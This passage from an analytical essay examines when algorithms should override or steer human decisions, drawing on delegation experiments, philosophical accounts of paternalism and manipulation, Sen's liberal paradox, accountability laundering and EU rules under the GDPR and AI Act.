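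Travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51. Nearly a third of answers about mental health were "none". Across all areas, respondents handed over the entire task in 15% of answers and nothing in 16%.

Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of delegation. With other answers held constant, each extra point of trust was associated with 0.47 points more delegation, and each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with 0.08 points less. People therefore seem to think far more about whether the AI would do the job well than about what they would miss. These are correlations, though, and people may distrust an AI for reasons the survey did not ask about.

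Wheeler and colleagues argue that it matters who does the work, how closely the person stays involved, who leads, and who has authority over the result. They conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which an agent might, for example, find a time for an appointment but wait for approval before booking it. Their count gives only modest support for the idea that people often want to keep authority. Of 2,156 written descriptions of how the AI should help, 48% asked it to carry out the task, and 8.8% explicitly kept approval, choice or the final decision for a human. Some of the other respondents may have taken their final say for granted. The question also went only to people who wanted at least some help from AI, which leaves out those most likely to object to losing control.

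The survey described imaginary AI systems to people who mostly knew AI well. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 participants used a real one and could compare three ways of working with it. They played bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips whose value differed from player to player. The same language model provided all three kinds of help, and players could choose to play any turn without it. As an adviser, it suggested a move that the player could accept or change. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had drafted. As a delegate, it moved for the player, who had no veto.

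| Mode | Would choose it for future games | Group's gain over human-only groups, in points of the maximum possible |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 0.6 |
| Coach | 15% | 2.6 |
| Delegate | 19% | 8.4 |

The remaining 21% wanted no AI. The most popular mode was the least useful, and fewer than a fifth of players preferred the most useful one.

The popularity figures are more reliable than the performance figures. The delegate's gain was statistically significant before correcting for the three modes tested (p = 0.033) but not after (p = 0.10), and the human-only groups came from an earlier study. The gain is also suspiciously large. It implies that groups with the delegate reached about 62% of the maximum, while simulated groups made up entirely of the AI reached 59.5%. Players used the delegate for fewer than half of their offers, so it would be odd if their groups outperformed the all-AI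 groups.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between modes to a "human filter": players with an adviser or coach ignored or watered down good suggestions. Players did change 29% of the adviser's offers, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it. But this cannot explain much of the difference, because the AI helped start about as many completed trades with the adviser as with the delegate, and those trades gained almost as much (3.20 units against 3.29). Measured by gain per trade times number of trades, nearly 90% of the adviser's shortfall came from offers that players made without the AI. The average gain from those offers was 2.68 units in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. The delegate's bolder offers may have taught the other players to trade more boldly, as Zhu and colleagues suggest, but the adviser games had just as many good AI offers and showed no such effect.

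The game's rules may also have favoured the delegate. The model took about 10 seconds to respond in a 60-second turn, which left players less time to think about its advice. Players also did not know when an AI had made an offer, and in the two-player games described earlier, people cooperated less when they knew they were dealing with an AI.

### Whether the gap is a mistake

If players prefer the adviser because they underestimate the delegate, they are making a mistake, and better information should change their minds. If they know what control costs them and still want it, they are giving up money for something they value. Owens and colleagues make a similar distinction in their working paper, where they think money lost through mistaken beliefs plainly reduces welfare but money given up for control may not.

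The negotiation experiment can't show whether players valued control for its own sake or expected better results from deciding themselves, because the instructions deliberately left out that the AI was better than most people. One player liked the adviser because "I still have full control", which sounds like valuing control itself. Another rejected AI altogether and expected to make better decisions alone, a prediction that may have been wrong.

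However, a fully informed player could reasonably have chosen the adviser to keep control. Access to the delegate raised the average player's own gains by about 16%, though this estimate is uncertain. That is only slightly more than the 8% to 15% that quiz-takers in Owens and colleagues' experiment gave up for control when they could compare the odds.

In the shapes experiment, participants did know the price of control. They saw the algorithm's success rate and fee in every round, and could estimate afterwards how often they had made the profitable choice about whether to delegate. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that participants knowingly paid for control, and suggest that people may have come to like choosing because it usually gets them something that suits them better. The preference would then be a rule of thumb that fails when an algorithm chooses better. But a preference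 with such an origin can still be real. People probably like sugar because sweet food was once worth seeking out, and they still enjoy dessert.

The value of the final say also depends on how welfare is defined. If welfare means satisfying people's preferences, the shapes experiment is good evidence that the final say has value, because participants knew what they were giving up to keep it. The evidence is weaker if welfare depends on people's experience, because the experiment measured what they chose, not whether choosing made them feel better.

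Even a genuine preference for control can justify only the losses of the person who has it. In the bargaining game, a player who made poor offers by hand also deprived the other two players of good trades.

### Authority over other people

A judge's mistakes harm defendants and crime victims but have very little effect on the judge. The estimates from the quiz and shapes experiments do not apply to judges, because participants in those experiments had their own money at stake.

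An experiment that measures what authority over others is worth has to put someone else's money at stake, as *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) does. Participants did a logic task and then decided whether a third party's pay would depend on their own performance or on a delegate's. The delegate was another participant for some and an algorithm for others. The experimenters programmed the algorithm to perform as well as the human participants, so that no one had reason to think one kind of delegate was more capable.

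People may even prefer to give up a decision when it concerns someone else. *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* models delegation as something that can feel like either a loss of control or a relief from responsibility.

Social welfare should arguably include a judge's or manager's liking for control, since economists normally count job satisfaction. If a checkout assistant's boredom counts, it seems arbitrary to ignore a manager's frustration. A pricing manager may have accepted lower pay for a job that offered discretion, and an algorithm that blocks her discounts takes away part of what she got in return.

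The case against counting a judge's liking for control is that judges hold their power for other people's benefit. Suppose an override would prevent €15 of harm to defendants and victims per case, and the judge values her final say at €20 per case. Counting that value would mean leaving the decision with her, and her claim to power would grow stronger the more she enjoyed it. If she instead hated responsibility, her relief would count in favour of an override even if the algorithm made more mistakes than she did.

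Whether a decision maker's enjoyment of the final say should count as a benefit seems to depend on who bears the losses it causes. A company's owners can accept somewhat lower profits to keep its managers happy, and if they do, the managers' satisfaction counts like any other benefit. Defendants have not agreed to bear losses so that a judge can enjoy her authority, so her enjoyment should not offset those losses. The consequences of taking her authority away can still count. If experienced judges resign, the cost of training their replacements belongs in K. A pay rise that persuades them to stay does not, because it only moves money from the court to the judges.

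### When an override is worth its cost

Once the four kinds of agency are separate, the condition for an override to raise welfare is short:

errors avoided per case × cost of an error > lost value of the final say + other costs

All amounts are per case. The other costs include running the system, handling appeals, lost enjoyment and any later loss of skill. If an override prevents 10 errors per 100 cases and each error costs €1,000, the left side is 0.10 × €1,000 = €100. The override is justified only if the losses on the right stay below €100. An override had the same advantage over the cautious loan officer when the algorithm's estimate was 90%.

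Whether a final say is worth €100 depends heavily on how its value grows with the stakes, which the experiments do not show. Suppose a correct decision pays the investor €1,000, an error pays nothing, and she is right 80% of the time, so she expects €800 from each decision. If she would give up 8% to 15% of that to keep the final say, the same share as the quiz-takers, it is worth €64 to €120 to her, and the override could leave her better or worse off. If she would give up only about a dollar whatever the stakes, the amount the quiz-takers gave up, the override would leave her clearly better off.

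The number of errors avoided is also uncertain, because it depends on what the person would do with the final say. In the hypothetical figures below, the algorithm makes 10 errors in 100 cases when it decides, and the alternative is to let the person decide with its advice.

| What the person does with the advice | Errors per 100 cases | Most that an override can cost per case and still raise welfare |
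|---|---|---|
| Suspects a slant and ignores it | 20 | €100 |
| Relies on it and examines cases less carefully | 16 | €60 |
| Counts shared evidence twice | 14 | €40 |
| Follows it every time | 10 | €0 |
| Departs from it only when her private information justifies it | 7 | No override is worthwhile |

In the last row, the override adds three errors per 100 cases and loses €30 a case, even before counting the value of agency. Xu would leave the decision to the person here because her information changes her decisions in ways the designer would want. Taking the decision away from someone who always follows the algorithm's advice prevents no errors, but she still loses a final say that she may value.

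People can also respond to the override itself. If applicants stopped volunteering information once they knew that no human would read it, the algorithm might make 15 errors instead of 10. The most the override could cost and still be better than leaving the decision to a person who ignores advice would then fall from €100 to €50.

### Letting people opt out

Because people value control so differently, letting them opt out of an override can turn an average loss into an average gain. Suppose an override saves €100 in errors per case and has other costs of €10. A third of users value the final say at €20, a third at €80 and a third at €200. Imposing the override on everyone loses €10 a case on average, because the net saving is €90 and the average user gives up control worth €100. If users can opt out, those who value control at €200 do so. The others gain €70 and €10 a case, and the average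 gain across all users is about €27.

Choosing to delegate may also reduce the loss for those who stay. In one version of the experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants decided before each period whether an algorithm would set all their prices. Those who delegated could not override it during the period but could take back control in the next, so they still decided who set their prices. People sometimes seek out such limits. In *Bias-Self-Management*, participants chose contracts that they expected to make their future selves work harder.

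An opt-out does not guarantee that everyone chooses well. A user who overestimates her own accuracy will refuse an override that would have left her better off, even counting the value she places on control. Others may accept an override because they feel they have little choice. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* describes people trading control over decisions for economic security, and a borrower who needs a loan may agree to almost any method of deciding whether she gets it.

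Who can opt out also matters. An investor who refuses the robo-adviser is harmed by her own mistakes, but if a judge could refuse an override because she valued her authority, her mistakes would harm defendants.

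## Consent, deception and responsibility

A system with an opt-out depends on the user's agreement. Many systems have no opt-out, and some steer people without telling them. Their designers can still defend them by citing better outcomes, which raises the question of whether a gain in welfare is enough to justify taking control of someone's decision.

Suppose an investor orders her pension platform to move all €100,000 of her savings into shares in the company she works for. The platform's algorithm puts the chance of a heavy loss at 20% and calculates that, allowing for the risk, staying in a broad fund is worth €4,000 more to her. In each of these versions, the money stays in the fund:

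- **Open override:** the platform refuses the order and tells her so.
- **Slanted recommendation:** the platform tells her the chance of a heavy loss is 40%, and she cancels the order.
- **Prior rule:** a year earlier, she told the platform to reject any order that would put more than 10% of her savings into one company, and it does.

Suppose the refusal annoys her as much as losing €500 would, and the prior rule annoys her as much as losing €100. She notices no harm from the false figure. If welfare depends only on how her life feels to her, the override gains €3,500, the prior rule €3,900 and the deception €4,000. Many people would still call the deception the worst. If they are right, either welfare includes more than experience, or the investor has a claim against being deceived that is separate from welfare.

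### The argument for taking control

The case for control rests on four premises:

1. Taking control would make people better off.
2. No less intrusive measure would do as well.
3. If so, nobody has a right that stands in the way.
4. The designer is entitled to be the one who takes control.

A designer can misjudge the gain by mistaking knowledge for bias. The judge who is more lenient towards women may be an example, since Xu and Dean cite a 1990 study in which released women were more likely than released men to appear in court.

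Some evidence suggests that honest advice is not enough. Xu and Dean cite a study in which machine-learning recommendations did not help clinicians choose antidepressants more accurately. With or without the recommendations, the clinicians did worse than the system alone. Two other studies found that risk-assessment tools had little overall effect on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions. But the hiring experiment described earlier shows that better-designed advice can outperform automation, so a failed first attempt at advice does not show that control is necessary. The pension platform could at least state the true risk and hold the order for a day.

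### Mill's objection

John Stuart Mill attacked the premise that no right stands in the way in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant".

Mill did allow a stranger to seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because that person does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the stranger should warn him and let him decide. The investor's order is like crossing the risky bridge. The platform may make sure she understands the danger, but if she does and still wants the shares, Mill would let her buy them.

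Mill objected to overriding people's choices for their own good partly because people usually know their own circumstances and feelings better than anyone else does. This reason weakens as algorithms get better at predicting what people want. Mill also thought that people develop judgement and character by making choices, and better predictions do not weaken that reason.

The philosopher Sarah Conly replies in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that people make predictable mistakes that defeat their own aims, and that stopping them can show more concern for those aims than standing by. Her argument works well for someone about to pay high fees for a fund identical to a cheaper one, but it is weaker for the investor, who may want a stake in a company she helped to build. The platform's €4,000 figure depends on how much she values that stake, which perhaps only she knows.

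Mill's principle protects only choices that mainly affect the chooser, so it gives a judge no right to decide whether someone else goes to jail. Overriding the judge is meant to protect defendants and the public, so it is not paternalism. Some cases fall in between. If the investor's savings must also support her children, Mill would hold her answerable for breaking a definite obligation to them.

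### Helping people by their own standards

Sunstein, whose *Brave new world?* discussed the harm people do to their future selves, defends a milder form of paternalism. He and the economist Richard Thaler proposed in *Nudge* (2008) that influences on choice should make people better off by their own judgment. Sunstein applies this idea to "choice engines", AI systems that recommend options suited to each person. These systems could correct for missing information and short-sightedness while leaving the person free to refuse. He also warns that a self-interested designer could use them to exploit people.

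It is not obvious when people should judge an override. If the platform asks the investor in ten years whether she is glad it stopped her, her answer will probably depend on the share price. The shares had a 20% chance of a heavy loss, so they will probably have held up, and she may resent a decision that was sensible at the time.

Sunstein's best reply is to give her accurate information and ask for her judgement beforehand. But if she would then choose the fund, telling her the truth should be enough, and if she would still choose the shares, stopping her does not serve her own standards. Controlling her choice therefore seems necessary by her own standards mainly when she knows what she wants but expects to act against it.

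The prior rule fits that case. She may know that she gets carried away after good news at work. She uses her final say in advance by agreeing to the rule, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast.

One objection is that she may have learned something since, so her current judgement could be better than last year's, and it is not clear why the earlier one should prevail. The platform can meet much of this objection by letting her cancel the rule with 30 days' notice, which stops her acting on an impulse but still lets her act on a lasting change of mind. Mill also set an outer limit on such commitments. He denied that anyone could validly sell himself into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justified respecting his choices.

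Consent covers only what the person understood, and accepting the terms of service is poor evidence that someone understood a clause buried in them. One person also cannot consent on another's behalf. For example, a judge can accept a rule that limits her discretion, but her acceptance does not make the rule fair to defendants.

### What makes a recommendation manipulative

The slanted recommendation leaves the investor free to buy the shares, so anyone who objects to it has to identify a wrong other than the loss of a choice. Philosophers disagree about what that wrong is.

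In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), Sunstein calls an influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. A countdown clock that rushes a buyer is a clear example. The investor's case is harder to classify because she may think carefully about the 40% figure. Sunstein could reply that reflecting on a false figure is not enough, but then the main objection seems to be that the figure is false.

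Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) argues that manipulation is wrong because of the manipulator's aim, which is to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions worse by the manipulator's own standards. The platform believes the figure is 20% and wants the investor to believe it is 40%, so it manipulates her even if it means well.

Xu and Dean describe a loan manager who treats a 0.8 chance of repayment as 0.67. If an algorithm reports 0.94, he acts as though the chance were 0.8, which is the figure the designer believes. On Noggle's account, this false report arguably does not manipulate him, because it moves his working belief towards the truth. Lowering the scores of a group he favours is different, because it makes his beliefs less accurate in order to offset his preference for that group.

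The manager might still resent the 0.94 adjustment, and Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account of manipulation can explain why. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), they describe it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. The manager cannot allow for an adjustment he doesn't know about. The usual objection is that some manipulation is open, as when a relative openly tries to make someone feel guilty. They could answer that open pressure may be wrong for other reasons, but its target can at least recognise and resist it.

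Their account suggests a practical test of whether a recommendation would still work if the designer explained how it was chosen. An honest warning about the shares passes, but the 40% figure does not. However, a recommendation can pass the test and still control the outcome. In the earlier example where the algorithm reports only "approve" or "refuse", the decider follows every recommendation despite knowing about the slant.

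A designer could also ask decision-makers for permission to slant the reports they receive. The manager who misreads probabilities might gladly agree, as some people set their watches five minutes fast. The officer who favours his own group would have no such reason to agree. If he learned of the slant, he would correct for it, and the reports would lose much of their information, as in the cheap-talk model. Asking permission is therefore more likely to work when the slant corrects a mistake than when it is meant to overcome a preference gap.

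### Sen's theorem

If people have a right to make some decisions themselves, an economist could count the value of having the final say as part of total welfare, or treat the right as a constraint that rules out some options however much welfare they would produce. Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) shows that the difference matters, because such constraints can rule out an option that everyone prefers to the outcome.

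Sen set three requirements for a rule that chooses among social outcomes. The rule should work whatever people's preferences are. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule should not choose the second when the first is available. At least two people should each have the final say over at least one pair of outcomes, which might differ only in a detail of that person's private life. Sen proved that no rule can meet all three requirements and always find an acceptable outcome.

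His example concerned who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A similar one involves the app that replaces its user's lunch with a salad. An employer has one licence, which can go to Ann, to Bob or to nobody. Ann dislikes the app and would prefer that nobody use it, but she would rather use it herself than have it steer Bob, who is easily led. Bob would like to use it, but he would enjoy seeing Ann eat salad even more. The numbers are each person's welfare under each outcome.

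| | Ann uses the app | Bob uses the app | Nobody uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Bob | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 8 | 10 |

Ann has the final say over whether she uses the app or nobody does, and she prefers nobody, which rules out giving it to her. Bob has the final say over whether he uses it or nobody does, and he prefers to use it, which rules out leaving it unused. The only remaining option is to give it to Bob, but both of them would rather Ann had it, so unanimous preference rules that out too and no option is left.

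Comparing welfare totals never leads to this deadlock. Suppose a person loses *v* when someone else overrules their choice about their own lunch. Ann then loses *v* if she has to use the app, and Bob loses *v* if nobody may use it. The total is 16 − *v* if Ann gets the app, 8 if Bob gets it and 10 − *v* if nobody does. So Ann gets the app if *v* is below 8, and Bob gets it if *v* is above 8.

The drawback of this approach is that Ann's say over her own lunch depends on how much Bob enjoys interfering with it. If *v* is 7, using the app leaves her at −1, so she would now rather Bob had it. Maximizing the total still gives her the app, because Bob's extra 2 units of enjoyment outweigh her loss of 1.

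Robert Nozick defended the other approach in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his view, rights first limit the available outcomes, and society can rank only those that remain. Bob then uses the app, and Ann is protected from his preferences, however strong. But with the original numbers, both would be better off if Ann used it. Treating the final say as a constraint can therefore lead to an outcome that everyone affected would want to change.

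Ann and Bob could agree to change it. In *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974), Allan Gibbard proposed letting people give up a right when using it would leave them worse off. Ann could promise to use the app if Bob gave up the licence. But once he had, she would prefer to stop using the app, so somebody would have to check her lunches to make sure she kept her promise. Sen objected that enforcing such promises could itself threaten personal liberty.

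Sen took the theorem as a reason to doubt that unanimous preference should always prevail, particularly when the preferences concern someone else's private life. An economist who agrees could leave Bob's pleasure in Ann's salad out of the total, as one might leave out a judge's enjoyment of power. The theorem shows that nobody can promise to always respect both a minimal right to decide and unanimous preference, but it does not show that rights outweigh welfare. One compromise is to override the right only when the gain is very large, though someone must then decide how large the gain has to be.

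### Who is entitled to take control

Even when stopping someone would be justified, not everyone has the authority to do it. The investor's neighbour could be right about the shares and still have no authority to block her order. A pension platform can get that authority from a contract, and a public agency needs a basis in law.

A public dispute in November 2026 raised this question about far more capable systems. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic thought humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that society would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI, though he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even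 if they decide worse. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both argued for human control. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will, and that he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The distinction matters because a passenger can agree to a self-driving car without giving it any authority over other people's laws or incomes. But some systems do both, such as an algorithm that decides bail. It completes a narrow task and also exercises the state's power to jail people, so its accuracy alone cannot give it that authority.

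### Control without blame

Whoever has authority over a decision normally has to answer for the result. Steering can separate authority from responsibility, which critics call accountability laundering. If a lender slants a score and the officer then refuses the loan, the file records the refusal as the officer's decision, and the officer has to defend it even though the score's designer controlled the result.

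Xu and Dean describe steering as a "soft" way to carry out the algorithm's decision, close to replacing the human. They also say that organisations often leave people the final decision to preserve human agency and accountability. A designer with full control could make people appear to have agency and accountability while removing most of both.

Misplaced blame also reduces welfare. Suppose a flaw in the algorithm causes a wrongful refusal that costs an applicant €1,000, and the designer could prevent it for €300. A designer who had to pay the full €1,000 would fix the flaw. If the officer bears 80% of the cost, the designer expects to pay only €200 and leaves the flaw in place. The officer has a reason to fix the flaw but cannot see it, so society loses a net €700 each time.

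Companies sometimes blame a machine instead of an employee. When Lufthansa's fares rose after its rival Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, the airline blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that companies can't hide behind algorithms. *Hiding Behind Machines* tested whether shifting blame to a machine works.

In that experiment, described earlier, 149 participants chose whether their own answer or a delegate's would determine a third party's bonus. The third party could then raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, and stated in advance what they would do after each possible result. Average adjustments after a wrong answer were positive in every case:

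| Delegate available | Decision-maker's own answer was wrong | Delegate's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | +€0.73 | +€0.83 |
| An algorithm | +€0.85 | +€1.30 |

People who delegated to an algorithm that failed did better than people who failed by themselves (p = 0.041). The difference was not significant when the delegate was human, or when the answer was right. This is fairly weak evidence that delegating to a machine reduces blame more than delegating to a person does. The direct comparison is between €1.30 with an algorithm and €0.83 with a person, a gap of €0.47 with a standard error of about €0.38 on the published figures. Participants did not seem to exploit the effect, as 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, a difference that could be due to chance.

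Other findings are mixed. *Hiding Behind Machines* cites work by Bigman and colleagues suggesting that discrimination by an algorithm causes less outrage than discrimination by a person. It also cites an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which sharing a decision with a machine did not significantly change how responsible or guilty people felt.

Research on human intermediaries is more directly relevant to accountability laundering. According to *Hiding Behind Machines*, experiments by Hill (2015) and by Oexl and Grossman (2013) found that decision-makers could shift blame to an intermediary who had no real power or could not produce a fair result. An officer whose final decision is always the one the designer wants is in a similar position.

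### When a nominal human makes things worse

Requiring a human to sign off on an algorithm's decision can weaken accountability, because the person who signs may take the blame for the system's failure. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that people are often unable to provide the oversight that policies expect of them. The policies can then make a faulty system look safe and shift responsibility from the agency that chose it to the staff who use it. Green proposes that agencies must justify using an algorithm, and show that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it.

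The best reply is that some human decision-makers do provide a check. The Allegheny hotline workers, for example, continued to investigate families whose risk scores were wrongly low. Human decision-makers can also listen to the affected person and give reasons, which is valuable even when the decision stays the same.

Real oversight depends on whether the officer reviewing an algorithm's recommendations has the time, information and power to reject them. Inserting some known errors and counting how many she catches tests this better than measuring how often she agrees with the algorithm, because an attentive officer will often agree with a good system. If she misses nearly all of the errors, her approval mainly protects the designer from blame.

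### Where European law draws the line

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

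The word "solely" seems to let a firm avoid the rule by adding a human who decides in name only. The Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA ruling, described earlier, narrowed this loophole by covering scores that lenders draw on strongly. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the credit agency could say that it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score it had not produced. Protection under the ruling therefore depends on how much the score determines the result. It is weaker against steering that shifts many decisions slightly, because a loan officer who often departs from the score may not be drawing strongly on it.

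The AI Act deals with deception more directly. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The pension platform's false figure might fall outside the ban because it leaves the investor better off. A false credit score might still be covered, since the article also applies to harm to someone other than the person deceived.

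Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used for credit scoring and hiring. The current wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly, stay alert to over-reliance, and disregard or reverse any output. Covertly altering scores would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that overseers can interpret them correctly.

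The article does not clearly require a person to make every decision, although Xu interprets it as doing so. It may allow selective automation if a person can step in and reverse the system's output.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), signed in July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was a delay in the technical standards that companies need to show compliance. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard.

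Systems already in use get more time. A private lender's model that is on the market before December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

Article 22 of the GDPR could also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed restructuring it in a separate package. An early Council draft appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The Council agreed its negotiating position on the package in October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported that talks on a final text could begin only once Parliament had agreed its own position, so the existing Article 22 remained in force.
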